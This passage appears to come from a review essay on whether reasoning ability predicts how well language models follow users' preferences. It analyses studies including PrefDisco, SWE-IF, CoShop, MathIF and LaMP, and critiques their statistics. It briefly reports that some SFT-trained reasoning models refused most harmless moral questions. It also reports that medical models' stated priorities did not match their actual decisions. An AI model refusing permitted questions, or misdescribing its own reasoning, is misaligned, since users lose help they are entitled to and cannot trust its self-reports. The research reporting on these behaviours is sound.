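Capability varied much more on GDPVal and Terminal-Bench, so its contribution can be estimated directly. It explained 43 percent of the differences in CommitRank on GDPVal and 50 percent on Terminal-Bench, or correlations of about 0.66 and 0.71. Dai and colleagues attribute another 39 percent in each setting to differences between models that are independent of capability. The remaining 18 and 11 percent are presumably noise.

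These shares are rough because they are based on only 14 models. By the usual approximation, capability could explain anywhere from less than a tenth to about four fifths of the variance. The evidence for the independent part is reasonably strong on Terminal-Bench (*p* = 0.017) and borderline on GDPVal (*p* = 0.055).

If the independent part is a real trait, models that have it in one setting should have it in the others. The researchers tested this with Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between several rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Across the three settings, *W* was 0.62, or 0.58 after they removed the effect of capability. Both values are higher than chance would usually produce, but three random rankings already average a *W* of 0.33. A *W* of 0.62 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.43 between two settings, and 0.58 corresponds to 0.37. Leaving out one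 model family lowered *W* from 0.62 to as little as 0.43, an average correlation of about 0.15. There seems to be a modest general trait, but a good deal of the evidence for it comes from a single family.

Preference alignment may be partly habit. Each model's readiness to stop asking questions and start work was very stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 between settings. GPT-5.4 started work after one or two turns almost regardless of the task, while Qwen3.5-9B usually took six to eight. Asking more questions did not guarantee success, as Qwen3.5-9B's shopping results show. Training can also improve preference alignment, since fine-tuning on the shopping task raised this small model's scores.

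#### Is the problem reasoning or asking?

In another experiment, 50 people took the assistant's place and questioned the simulated user about five products. They put the right product first in 48 percent of sessions, compared with 37 percent for the best model. Dai and colleagues conclude that people outperform every model at this task, but on their other score, average reward, people did worse than all 14 models. People averaged 0.64, while the models ranged from 0.70 to 1.10. Perhaps people chose their first product carefully and put less effort into ordering the other fourteen.

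When the models read the conversations that people had conducted, their median first-place accuracy rose from about 25 to 49.5 percent, so they could evidently work out what the user wanted once someone had asked the right questions. Five products are a small basis for a general claim, but the result suggests that better inference alone would not have helped these models much. Choosing a good question may also take reasoning ability, however, so this experiment can't rule out that ability drives alignment.

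The researchers turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so the study doesn't show what the models could do with a long chain of thought. They measured capability by performance on the task in question, using leaderboard scores as a substitute in two of the three settings, and did not include mathematics tests. A broader measure of general reasoning ability could explain more or less of the difference in preference alignment.

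Relying on simulated users is a smaller concern here than in many studies, because the assistants' first-place accuracy was 41 percent with 75 real shoppers and 42 percent with simulated users. But those shoppers were looking for products they had already bought, so the comparison supports the simulator only for people who know what they want.

### Two very different correlations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, developed an alignment score and tested it on eight older models, from Falcon-7B to DeepSeek-R1. The score correlated at 0.88 with MATH, 0.83 with GPQA and 0.87 with MMLU. Taken at face value, the MATH correlation means that mathematical ability explains 77 percent of the variance in alignment scores.

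The alignment score, however, measures how closely a model's reasoning resembles that of a correct solution. The researchers collected correct, well-organized chains of thought and gave one to the model being tested as an example to imitate. A small language model then classified whether the steps in each pair supported each other, contradicted each other or did neither, and how certain that classification was. The score is high when the pattern of certainty in the tested model's chain resembles the pattern in the example. We would therefore expect models that are good at mathematics to score well, but a user who wanted a two-sentence answer might still be dissatisfied with all eight models.

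Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, studied a far larger sample and found almost no relation between a model's overall accuracy and its place in preference rankings. They used the results of 4,364 open models on five benchmarks, with 21,065 questions in total. To estimate preferences, they had reward models score each model's responses to the prompts of a sixth benchmark, twice for helpfulness and twice for honesty, and ranked the models by these scores.

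| Models compared | Helpfulness, ArmoRM | Helpfulness, GPT2 | Honesty, ArmoRM | Honesty, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (70 billion parameters or more): overall accuracy | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| The same models: reweighted questions | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 13 billion or more: overall accuracy | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| The same models: reweighted questions | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

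(The column headings give the quality and the reward model that scored it, and the figures are rank correlations.)

For the largest models, overall accuracy explained at most 4 percent of the variance in preference ranks. For the GPT2 helpfulness target, the more accurate of two models was preferred no more often than expected by chance.

The second and fourth rows show the correlations after Gutierrez and colleagues gave each question its own weight instead of counting all questions equally. They fitted the weights so that the weighted scores of smaller models reproduced the preference ranking, then applied the weights to larger models not used in the fitting. The correlations rose sharply. A model's right and wrong answers thus contain a lot of information about how a reward model will rank it, and most of that information is lost in the ordinary average.

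A weighted score designed to match preferences no longer measures general ability, so this doesn't mean that general ability predicts preference. The questions with the largest weights might test careful reading of instructions, which would help users directly, or they might just happen to separate models by their type of post-training. We would have to examine those questions closely to tell.

The near-zero correlation also doesn't show that real users are indifferent to ability, because the study used reward models instead of human votes. When two reward models rated the same responses for helpfulness, overall accuracy predicted one of the resulting rankings better than the other. The reward model is probably part of the reason the correlation is so low.

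### Why the range of models matters

The correlation between ability and alignment is lower when the models compared are similar in ability, even if ability affects alignment as much as before. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If we keep only the three most able of the invented models, C, D and E, the best-fitting line still rises by half a point of alignment for each point of ability, but the correlation drops from 0.69 to 0.40 and the share of variance explained from 47 to 16 percent. Ability varies less among these three models, while everything else that affects alignment varies as much as it did, so ability accounts for a smaller share of the variation in alignment.

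The size of the drop is predictable if the slope and the scatter around the line stay the same. Let *r* be the correlation among all models, and let *u* be the spread of ability in the smaller group as a fraction of the spread in the full one. The correlation in the smaller group is then

*ur*/√(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

If ability and alignment have a correlation of 0.8 across all models, the correlation will be 0.55 in a group with half the spread in ability and 0.32 in a group with a quarter of the spread. The share of variance in alignment that ability explains falls from 64 percent to 31 and then to 10, although a given gain in ability goes with the same gain in alignment in all three cases.

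Wang and colleagues' scores show the same effect. Their alignment score correlates with GPQA at 0.83 over all eight models and at 0.61 over the four strongest. Four models are too few for a reliable figure, but we would expect a drop after removing Falcon-7B and the other weak models. In Gutierrez and colleagues' data, the correlations are also lower for the largest models than for the 13-billion-parameter group. However, size is only a rough guide to ability, and the correlations for models of 30 billion parameters or more (0.33 and 0.37 for the two ArmoRM targets) are higher than for either group.

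Capability can explain little of the difference in alignment when the capability test is easy or when alignment scores are near the test's ceiling. In shopping, for example, models of widely varying ability all had alignment scores within about seven points of one another.

The lower correlation is the relevant one for someone choosing among the best current models, because the weak models are not real options. A reasoning leaderboard will therefore be a poor guide to preference alignment for that choice. The slope is a better measure of whether alignment improves as ability rises, because restricting the range of ability leaves it largely unchanged.

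### Wrong facts or wrong priorities?

A model can give a user the wrong recommendation because it misjudges the facts, or because it judges them correctly but gives the wrong weight to the possible outcomes. Greater ability should reduce the first kind of error, but it is less clear that it would reduce the second. A correlation between ability and preference alignment does not distinguish between them.

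Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate general ability from preference alignment in medical decisions. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out, or defer. They then calculated which penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral would best explain the model's decisions, given its reported probabilities. Economists call priorities inferred from choices "revealed preferences".

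Suppose a model puts the probability of disease at 30 percent. If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the expected harm is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from ruling the disease out and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from diagnosing it, so the model should diagnose. If the two errors are equally bad, the expected harm from ruling it out falls to 0.3, below the 0.7 from diagnosing, so the model should rule it out. Two models with identical medical knowledge can therefore give opposite advice, and at most one of them will suit a patient who is mainly afraid of a missed case.

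The team tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic problems. The inferred weighting of missed cases against false alarms, together with the reported probabilities, reproduced between 61 and 82 percent of each model's decisions. The models' stated weighting reproduced only 24 to 60 percent. A user who asks one of these models how it weighs the two errors may thus get an answer that doesn't describe its decisions.

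Reasoning had mixed effects. When the prompt included the true probability of disease, GPT-5 at the high reasoning setting and DeepSeek-R1 became almost perfectly consistent, and their inferred costs explained 99 percent of their decisions. But a model can be consistent while applying different costs than the user would. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to apply, GPT-5 at the high setting came close to the target most often, while DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, was the most likely to move in the wrong direction. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of cases at the high setting and 25 percent at the minimal one. This suggests that more reasoning helps, but the comparison covers only one model on four problems, and the researchers chose the target costs without asking patients.

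The separation between facts and priorities was also incomplete, because supplying the true probability changed the models' priorities as well as correcting their facts. The models acted as though deferring had become less desirable. When the researchers predicted how much each model's decisions would improve by assuming that only its facts had changed, their predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual improvements. Allowing for the change in priorities raised the correlation to 0.75.

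## Which strong reasoners follow preferences poorly?

Li and colleagues' PrefDisco tests how well models adapt to individual users. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave answers that fit users' preferences slightly worse when it asked about those preferences first than when it asked nothing. Asking improved the fit for o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released with o3 in April 2025. Like o3, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on average when they asked, while Claude Opus 4, another strong reasoner, did better.

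### What PrefDisco compares

The team took 100 problems from each of ten existing benchmarks, on subjects from competition mathematics to medicine and social situations. They paired each problem with ten of 100 invented users, creating 10,000 scenarios. They then tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model received only the problem. In the discovery condition, the team told it to learn about the user first, in up to five turns of conversation. In the oracle condition, it received the problem and the user's full profile.

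GPT-4.1 then grades the answer on every attribute in the user's profile. The paper calls the weighted sum of these grades, described in the first section, PrefAlign. A second score, NormAlign, shows how much of the possible improvement a model achieved by asking. It compares the PrefAlign scores from the three conditions:

NormAlign = 100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

Suppose a model scores 3.0 at baseline, 4.2 with the full profile and 2.8 after a conversation. Its NormAlign is 100 × (−0.2)/1.2, or about −17. A score of 0 would mean the conversation made no difference, and 100 would mean the model did as well after the conversation as it did with the full profile.

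One of the paper's examples shows how a conversation can make an answer worse. Lan, a 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, asks Claude 3.5 Haiku a percentage problem about students at a party. Her profile has 23 attributes, including a liking for pictures, reassurance and comparisons with gardening. The model asks whether she wants a step-by-step solution, and she says yes. It then uses its second question to confirm the numbers in the problem, which reveals nothing more about her, and writes a solution much like its generic one but without the final check. PrefAlign falls from 2.82 for the generic solution to 2.56. When given her full profile, the model greets her in Vietnamese, compares the students to flowers in a bouquet and scores 4.06. The conversation's NormAlign is therefore −21, although all three answers are correct.

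### Newer and larger models were not reliably better

NormAlign was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29 percent). It averaged 6.9 over all 210, so models typically gained only a small part of what the full profile would have given them.

The contrast between o3 and o4-mini is among the largest in the results. In the order MATH, AIME, LogiQA, MascQA, MedQA, ScienceQA, MMLU, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, their average scores are:

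o3: (−6.0 + 5.3 − 50.4 − 9.0 − 5.9 + 12.8 − 5.8 + 0.1 + 2.6 + 3.8)/10 ≈ −5

o4-mini: (21.9 + 20.5 + 26.0 + 25.1 + 23.8 + 16.7 + 23.2 + 7.5 + 16.0 + 17.4)/10 ≈ 20

Most of o3's negative average comes from its score of −50.4 on LogiQA, a test of logic. Without that task, its average is about 0, still 19 points below o4-mini's. o4-mini scored higher on all ten tasks. The table gives the same averages for other models.

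| Model | Average NormAlign | Tasks with a negative score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 19.8 | 0 of 10 |
| o3 | −5.3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | −5.8 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11.1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 14.0 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −3.8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.2 | 5 |

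GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-4.1 on every task. Claude 3 Opus beat the newer Claude Sonnet 4 on nine of ten tasks, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher average score than any later Sonnet in the study. Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the older and cheaper models, had the highest average score. Newer models usually reason better, so these comparisons suggest that better reasoning does not automatically make a model better at adapting to a user through conversation. One exception is Claude Opus 4, which did better than Claude 3 Opus.

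### How much weight the scores can bear

A model with a low NormAlign can still give its users good answers. For example, a model that scored 3.6 at baseline, 3.55 after a conversation and 4.4 with the profile would have a NormAlign of −6. A model that scored 2.8, 3.08 and 4.2 would have a NormAlign of 20, but its answers after the conversation would still fit its users less well than the first model's. NormAlign measures how much asking helped, relative to the model's own baseline and its score with the profile.

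NormAlign is also unstable when the oracle and baseline scores are close. A NormAlign of −50 could reflect a loss of 0.6 where the profile would have brought a gain of 1.2, or a loss of 0.1 where it would have brought a gain of 0.2. The first loss would matter to a user, but she would probably never notice the second. As long as the profile helps at all, the size of the gap between oracle and baseline doesn't affect the score's sign, so the count of 61 is more trustworthy than the size of any one score.

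The judge's scores are somewhat noisy. In Lan's case, it scored the generic answer 1 out of 5 for connecting the problem to the real world and the later answer 3, although both described the same school party and neither mentioned anything from her life. With her weights and scores, that difference alone accounts for about 7 points of NormAlign. Random errors like this should mostly cancel out over the 1,000 scenarios for each task, but systematic errors would not.

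Using language models to build the benchmark may have introduced a systematic bias. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the user profiles and grading criteria, and all three are among the six lowest-scoring of the 21 models. They would all land there by chance about 1.5 percent of the time, but a pattern noticed only after seeing the scores is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Perhaps a model's generic answers already match the criteria it tends to write, so it gains less from asking questions.

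Human annotators checked only whether the profiles contained relevant attributes. Three graduate students judged 400 attributes across 20 scenarios, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The paper also reports that annotators matched the majority vote 61.5 percent of the time. At least two of three annotators must agree on any yes-or-no question, so their average match with their own majority can't be below about 67 percent. If the figure is instead how often the language model's choice of attributes matched the annotators' majority, the model did little better than guessing.

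The users were simulated too, with instructions to answer each question in as few words as possible and volunteer nothing. Some real people behave like this, but many would complain about an answer they disliked or explain what they wanted without being asked.

### Would more questions have helped?

Models asked only about 1.5 questions per conversation. Alignment tended to be better in conversations with more questions (correlation 0.445), and the number of questions accounts for about 20 percent of the variance in alignment. Li and colleagues conclude that models ask too few questions.

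The prompt was partly responsible, because it instructed models to start by asking "one or two clarifying questions". Many did that and then answered. But the prompt also instructed them to hold back the full answer until they knew enough to personalize it, so a model with better judgment would have kept asking. Still, five good questions would reveal only a few of Lan's 23 attributes, so probably no model could have scored near 100.

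The researchers also required models to ask exactly two, four or eight questions. Alignment improved on the social tasks but fell on MATH and on MascQA, a materials science test, so simply making models ask more questions would not solve the problem. What they ask seems to matter more than how much they ask, since each additional question was associated with about four times as much improvement for Gemini models as for Claude models.

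### Does mathematics training make models inflexible?

Personalizing also made models less accurate. They answered 65.2 percent of problems correctly at baseline, 61.8 percent with the full profile (the oracle condition) and 60.1 percent after a conversation. Two thirds of the loss occurred in the oracle condition, which involved no conversation, so most of it came from fitting the answer to the user. Accuracy fell most on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, where it dropped by 12.1 percent, but it rose by 5.4 percent on CommonsenseQA.

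Li and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics is responsible. They argue that it rewards a narrow set of solution methods, and that a model that relies on those methods makes mistakes when a user needs a different one, such as an explanation without calculus. This is plausible, but the study compared finished models without varying their training, so it can't establish the cause.

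The alignment scores don't fit the explanation well. OpenAI's five reasoning models averaged 3.5 on NormAlign, and its two other models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, averaged 3.4. AIME had the highest average NormAlign of the ten tasks, although we would expect rigid mathematical habits to hurt alignment most there. It averaged 11.9, compared with 10.1 for SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning. Claude 3 Opus, which was released before reasoning models, had its worst result on AIME.

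The loss of accuracy also has simpler possible causes. In the discovery and oracle conditions, the prompt made fitting the user's preferences the "primary goal", so some models may have put correctness second. Some preferences may also make problems harder to solve, just as a human tutor would make more mistakes on a competition problem without algebra.

The gains on social tasks need checking too. In one example that the paper presents as a success for personalization, Gemini 1.5 Flash refuses to choose at baseline, then chooses C in both personalized conditions. The paper marks both of those answers as correct, although the answer key lists B.

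### Code that works and code that follows instructions

Programming allows a cleaner test of a user's stated preferences, because a program can check both whether the code works and whether it follows instructions. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added instructions to 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems. The instructions came from a set of 30 rules, most of them taken from a tool that professional programmers use to check code style. One rule limits line length, for example, and another sets the documentation format. Each task received five relevant rules that did not contradict one another.

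The table shows seven of the strongest of the 31 models tested. It lists the share of original problems each model solved and the share of tasks in which it followed all five instructions from a single prompt.

| Model | Practical tasks: code works | Practical tasks: follows all five | Contest problems: code works | Contest problems: follows all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.4% | 30.7% | 85.3% | 29.6% |
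| o4-mini | 52.3% | 41.3% | 81.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.4% | 25.7% | 74.5% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 34.4% | 71.5% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1% | 46.8% | 68.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.8% | 35.3% | 66.4% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.2% | 30.2% | 63.6% | 11.9% |

No model followed all five instructions half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most contest problems, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 followed instructions more often on them. The rank correlation between solving problems and following instructions is 0.21 on contest problems and 0.64 on practical tasks. Seven strong models are too few to estimate either correlation well, and their similar ability would also lower both.

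The instructions also made the code less likely to work, although none of them changed what the code had to do. On contest problems, adding five instructions reduced the number of working solutions by 12 percent for o4-mini and 2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When users gave the instructions one at a time over several turns, models on average followed more of them, but also broke more working code on practical tasks.

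To see which ability matters to people, Zhong and colleagues compared models' scores for following instructions and for writing working code with their ratings on the coding section of LMArena (a later name for Chatbot Arena), which has more than 800,000 votes. On practical tasks, the rank correlation with the ratings was over 0.1 higher for following instructions than for working code. On contest problems, working code was the better predictor. With 31 models, a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

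A weighted mix of the two scores matched the ratings better than either score alone. For practical tasks, the best mix gave instruction following a weight of 40 percent for the ordinary correlation and 70 percent for the rank correlation. But the best mix could not have done worse than either score, because the researchers chose the weights to fit these ratings and could have put all the weight on one score. A test on new models would be more convincing. The voters had not asked for short lines or a particular documentation format, so if instruction following does predict their votes, it is probably because models that follow such rules also follow what their users do ask for.

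### When users don't know what they want

The programmers in SWE-IF state their preferences in full, but a shopper may not know enough to do that. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the height of the ridges on the sole. She can't answer a question about it until someone explains why it matters.

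Their benchmark, CoShop, therefore divides product features into three types. Users can state a preference about the first type, such as price, as soon as an assistant asks. They need to see examples before they can do so for the second type, and a technical explanation for the third. In a small study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Examples led to a stated preference in 85 percent of cases, and explanations in 75 percent.

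In CoShop, a simulated user wants one particular item from a large catalog of clothes, films or books. An assistant talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalog and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features she has learned to care about. The pair succeeds if she picks the right item.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but 27.6 percent of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27.7 percent of conversations. Its success rate rose to 57 percent when simulated users could answer any question directly, so about 40 percent of its original failures came from features that questions alone could not uncover.

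GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and older model, did best in conversation, at 36 percent, ahead of two much stronger models. It averaged only about 40 percent when given full preferences, mainly because it often kept searching for films and books without finishing. In conversation, it used all five turns and showed more examples, and its users ended with more of their preferences formed.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, ended the conversation after two turns in 37 percent of cases and did far more searching on its own. Similarly, GPT-5.4 tended to start work after one or two turns in Dai and colleagues' task-alignment study. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions in a conversation, but a fifth of them were requests to confirm something the user had already said. Almost none of the models' messages explained a technical feature. The prompt described the three types of features and what each one requires, but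 the models did not act on this information. The prompt also included a reminder that users have limited attention, which may have encouraged GPT-5.2 to finish early.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the assistants' descriptions of example items with complete ones, and GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent. With access to the user's purchase history, the rate fell to 24 percent.

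CoShop probably exaggerates how badly these assistants would serve real shoppers. It counts only one item as correct, while a person might be equally happy with another pair of boots. A language model also identified which features each message mentioned, and it was correct for only 74 percent of questions, so an assistant may have asked a useful question without getting credit for it.

### Knowing a preference without acting on it

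*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants that operate websites apply what they learn about a user's preferences. Each of the 480 tasks leaves out a preference, such as whether the user travels by car or bicycle when she asks how long a journey will take. The assistant can find the missing preference only in records of how the user behaved on earlier tasks. The table shows how often four of the six models tested completed their tasks with different amounts of help.

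| Model | No information about the user | Preference inferred from past behavior | User's full profile | Only the relevant preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.7% | 15.6% | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 12.7% | 51.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9% | 11.7% | 41.9% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.3% | 10.4% | 25.2% | 40.8% |

The low scores in the second column are not good evidence that strong models fail to infer preferences, because the researchers had a small model, GPT-5 nano, infer the preference for every assistant from parts of only two past tasks. Two people who looked at 60 of the records identified the preference 86 percent of the time, so the information was there.

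The last two columns are more informative about the models themselves. With the full profile, an assistant has the preference it needs but must notice which one applies. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 51 percent of tasks with the profile and 71 percent when the researchers picked out the relevant preference, so it evidently overlooked or misapplied preferences it had been given. The gap was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that more capable assistants are better at finding the relevant preference, although they may simply be better at using websites. Skill at using websites also mattered. With inferred preferences, GPT-5 mini acted in line with the user's preference in 30 percent of tasks, according to an LLM judge, but completed only 12 percent.

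A similar gap appears in ordinary conversation. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models long chat histories from 100 invented users, who revealed their preferences either directly or through hints such as complaints about a bad experience. The models scored fairly similarly on multiple-choice questions about which answer would suit the user. But when they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were far ahead of the other five, including the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

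The multiple-choice scores may overstate the weaker models' ability, because the right option often stood out from the others. The same models did worse when they had to judge one option at a time. But the effect of a reminder suggests that they could often have used the preferences. Guo and colleagues also tested the models on preferences that the user had never expressed but that followed from ones she had. When a sentence told them to consider the user's past preferences, the five weaker models did better on these unexpressed preferences than they had on revealed ones without the reminder. PrefEval's one-sentence reminder had a similar effect.

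Prompting seems less effective when the model still has to find out what the user wants. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five models on shopping and travel tasks in which some preferences form only during the conversation and others turn out to be impossible to satisfy. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30 percent of the time. Telling models to decide at every step whether to ask or act did not improve results and hardly changed their behavior. A reminder can make a model use a preference only if it is already in the conversation. The newest models in these studies date from the spring of 2026, so later ones may do better.

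## Does training a model to reason make it worse at following users?

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on mathematics problems with extra instructions about the form of the answer. Models that solved more problems also tended to follow more of the instructions, with a correlation of 0.77 across the published scores. But when the researchers trained individual models to reason better, nearly every trained version followed fewer instructions than the model it started from.

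The two results are compatible, because developers of strong reasoners usually work on instruction following too. Researchers can test whether reasoning training itself does harm by comparing matched pairs, meaning the same model before and after the training. To test the effect of thinking time, they vary how long one finished model thinks, which leaves its weights unchanged. The two effects could differ, since training might make a model less likely to check what the user asked for, while extra thinking time gives the same model more chances to notice it.

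### Instructions about the form of an answer

Fu and colleagues' test, MathIF, has 420 prompts. Each combines a math problem, from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad questions, with up to three constraints from a list of 15. A constraint might require an answer in Chinese, exactly three bullet points, no commas, or a fixed closing phrase. A program checks compliance, and the main score is the share of prompts in which a model satisfies every constraint. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 50.7 percent. MathIF comes close to testing the first skill in preference following, acting on a stated preference, although few real users would ask for constraints such as avoiding commas.

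Most models also solved fewer problems when the prompt contained constraints, as they did on SWE-IF's coding tasks. The team sees further evidence of a trade-off in four models that gave fewer answers that were both correct and compliant than answers that were only one or the other. But this pattern would appear even if correctness and compliance were unrelated. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, solved 36 percent of the constrained problems and complied in 22 percent of them. If the two were unrelated, 8 percent of its answers would be both correct and compliant, 28 percent only correct and 14 percent only compliant.

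The training experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained each of four Qwen2.5 models in several ways. They used about 18,000 correct solutions from a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, for SFT, and rewarded correct final answers for reinforcement learning (RL). One variant added a small reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which each model satisfied every constraint.

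| Starting model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only | RL with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B became much worse at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) halved its compliance while raising its average mathematics score from 13.6 to 23.1 percent. None of the other three models lost more than about two percentage points of compliance, which is roughly one standard error for a comparison of this size, though scores near 10 percent leave little room to fall. Fifteen of the 16 trained versions scored below their starting point, but these are not 16 independent results because the four versions of each model share one baseline.

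The models' names and low starting scores suggest that these were base models, which had little training in following instructions. If so, the experiment shows the effect of training a base model on reasoning alone, but it can't show whether reasoning training makes a finished assistant worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues also compared finished assistants with reasoning models built on the same base, and the reasoning models did worse on two general tests of instruction following, IFEval and FollowBench. However, the assistants had been through instruction training that the reasoning models may have skipped, which could explain the difference.

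Part of the drop may occur because some models don't separate their reasoning from their answer, so a long worked solution can break a word limit or a ban on commas even when the final lines comply. Fu and colleagues note that models without such a separator generally did worse than others of their size. Rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for using one raised its compliance from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, most of the way back to its original level.

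### Examples of what a user likes

*Reasoning Meets Personalization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses LaMP, a benchmark in which a model sees examples of a person's past behavior and must predict or imitate that person, for example by tagging a film as they would or writing a title for their next scholarly paper. The score measures how well the model matches what the person did, which is related to what they want from an assistant but not the same.

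The comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its much larger R1 model. The two differ in more than reasoning training, because DeepSeek started from the base version of Llama, which lacks the instruction and preference training that Meta gave the Instruct version.

The distilled reasoning model did better than Llama on four of the seven tasks when given one relevant example from a user's history. With four examples, Llama did better on five tasks and tied on a sixth. The reasoning model fell behind because it gained less from the additional examples. In the news task, where the models had to sort articles as the user would, Llama's accuracy rose from 64.0 to 79.5 percent with more examples, while the reasoning model's stayed at about 70 percent.

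The distilled model's win on scholarly titles is less impressive than it looks, because it probably came from keeping to the format of a title. With one example, the model scored 0.406 for word overlap with the real title, against 0.148 for Llama. Llama's outputs averaged 145 tokens, far too long for a title, so most of their words could not match anything.

The result also depends on which models are compared. Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with four sizes of Qwen2.5. With four examples from the user, the reasoning version did worse than the ordinary one on six of seven personalization tasks at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but better on five of seven at 14 and 32 billion. Larger models may be able to learn to reason without getting worse at using the user's examples. The difference may instead come from the base models, because DeepSeek built the two small reasoning models from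 mathematics-specialized versions of Qwen2.5 and the two large ones from general versions.

Two further measurements help to explain the distilled Llama's failures. On tasks with a fixed set of valid answers, 33.8 percent of its replies were outside the required format, compared with 1.3 percent for Llama and 6.3 and 3.9 percent for the distilled Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In addition, 97.4 percent of the distilled Llama's chains of thought never mentioned the user's profile or intent. Its accuracy at picking the citation a user would choose still rose from 65.0 to 71.2 percent with more examples, so it was evidently using the examples without mentioning them.

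Better prompting recovered some of the loss. A template with instructions to analyze the user's history before answering raised the main score of the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen on all seven tasks, though some gains were tiny. The same template raised the 7-billion version's score on four tasks and lowered it on three.

### Safety and trustworthiness are different questions

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, the broadest comparison of models before and after reasoning training, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary assistants and reasoning models in six areas of what they call trustworthiness: refusing harmful requests, toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgment, privacy, and questions that go beyond the model's training data. None of these measures preference following, so a model could get worse in all six and still give most users what they want.

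The researchers grouped the reasoning models by training method. They treated distillation from a stronger model separately from other SFT on reasoning examples, although distillation is usually a form of SFT. The table gives average percentages for four of the areas.

| Measure | Ordinary assistants | SFT | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of responses, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
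| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgments | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Harmless moral questions refused | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Questions about events after training declined (higher is better) | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

In the remaining two areas, distilled models were worse at resisting harmful requests but better at protecting privacy. They resisted only 20 percent of harmful requests, compared with 80 percent for their ordinary counterparts. After seeing examples of how to refuse, they disclosed personal data in 5.1 percent of cases, compared with 22.4 percent for ordinary assistants and 82.7 percent for the SFT models.

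Kini and colleagues' main chart shows a decline in every area, but it combines the safety result from distilled models, the stereotyping result from RL models and the other four results from SFT models. No single training method produced declines in all six. The SFT models refused most harmless moral questions but gave away personal data more than 80 percent of the time, which looks more like general damage to small models than a change in how they respond to users.

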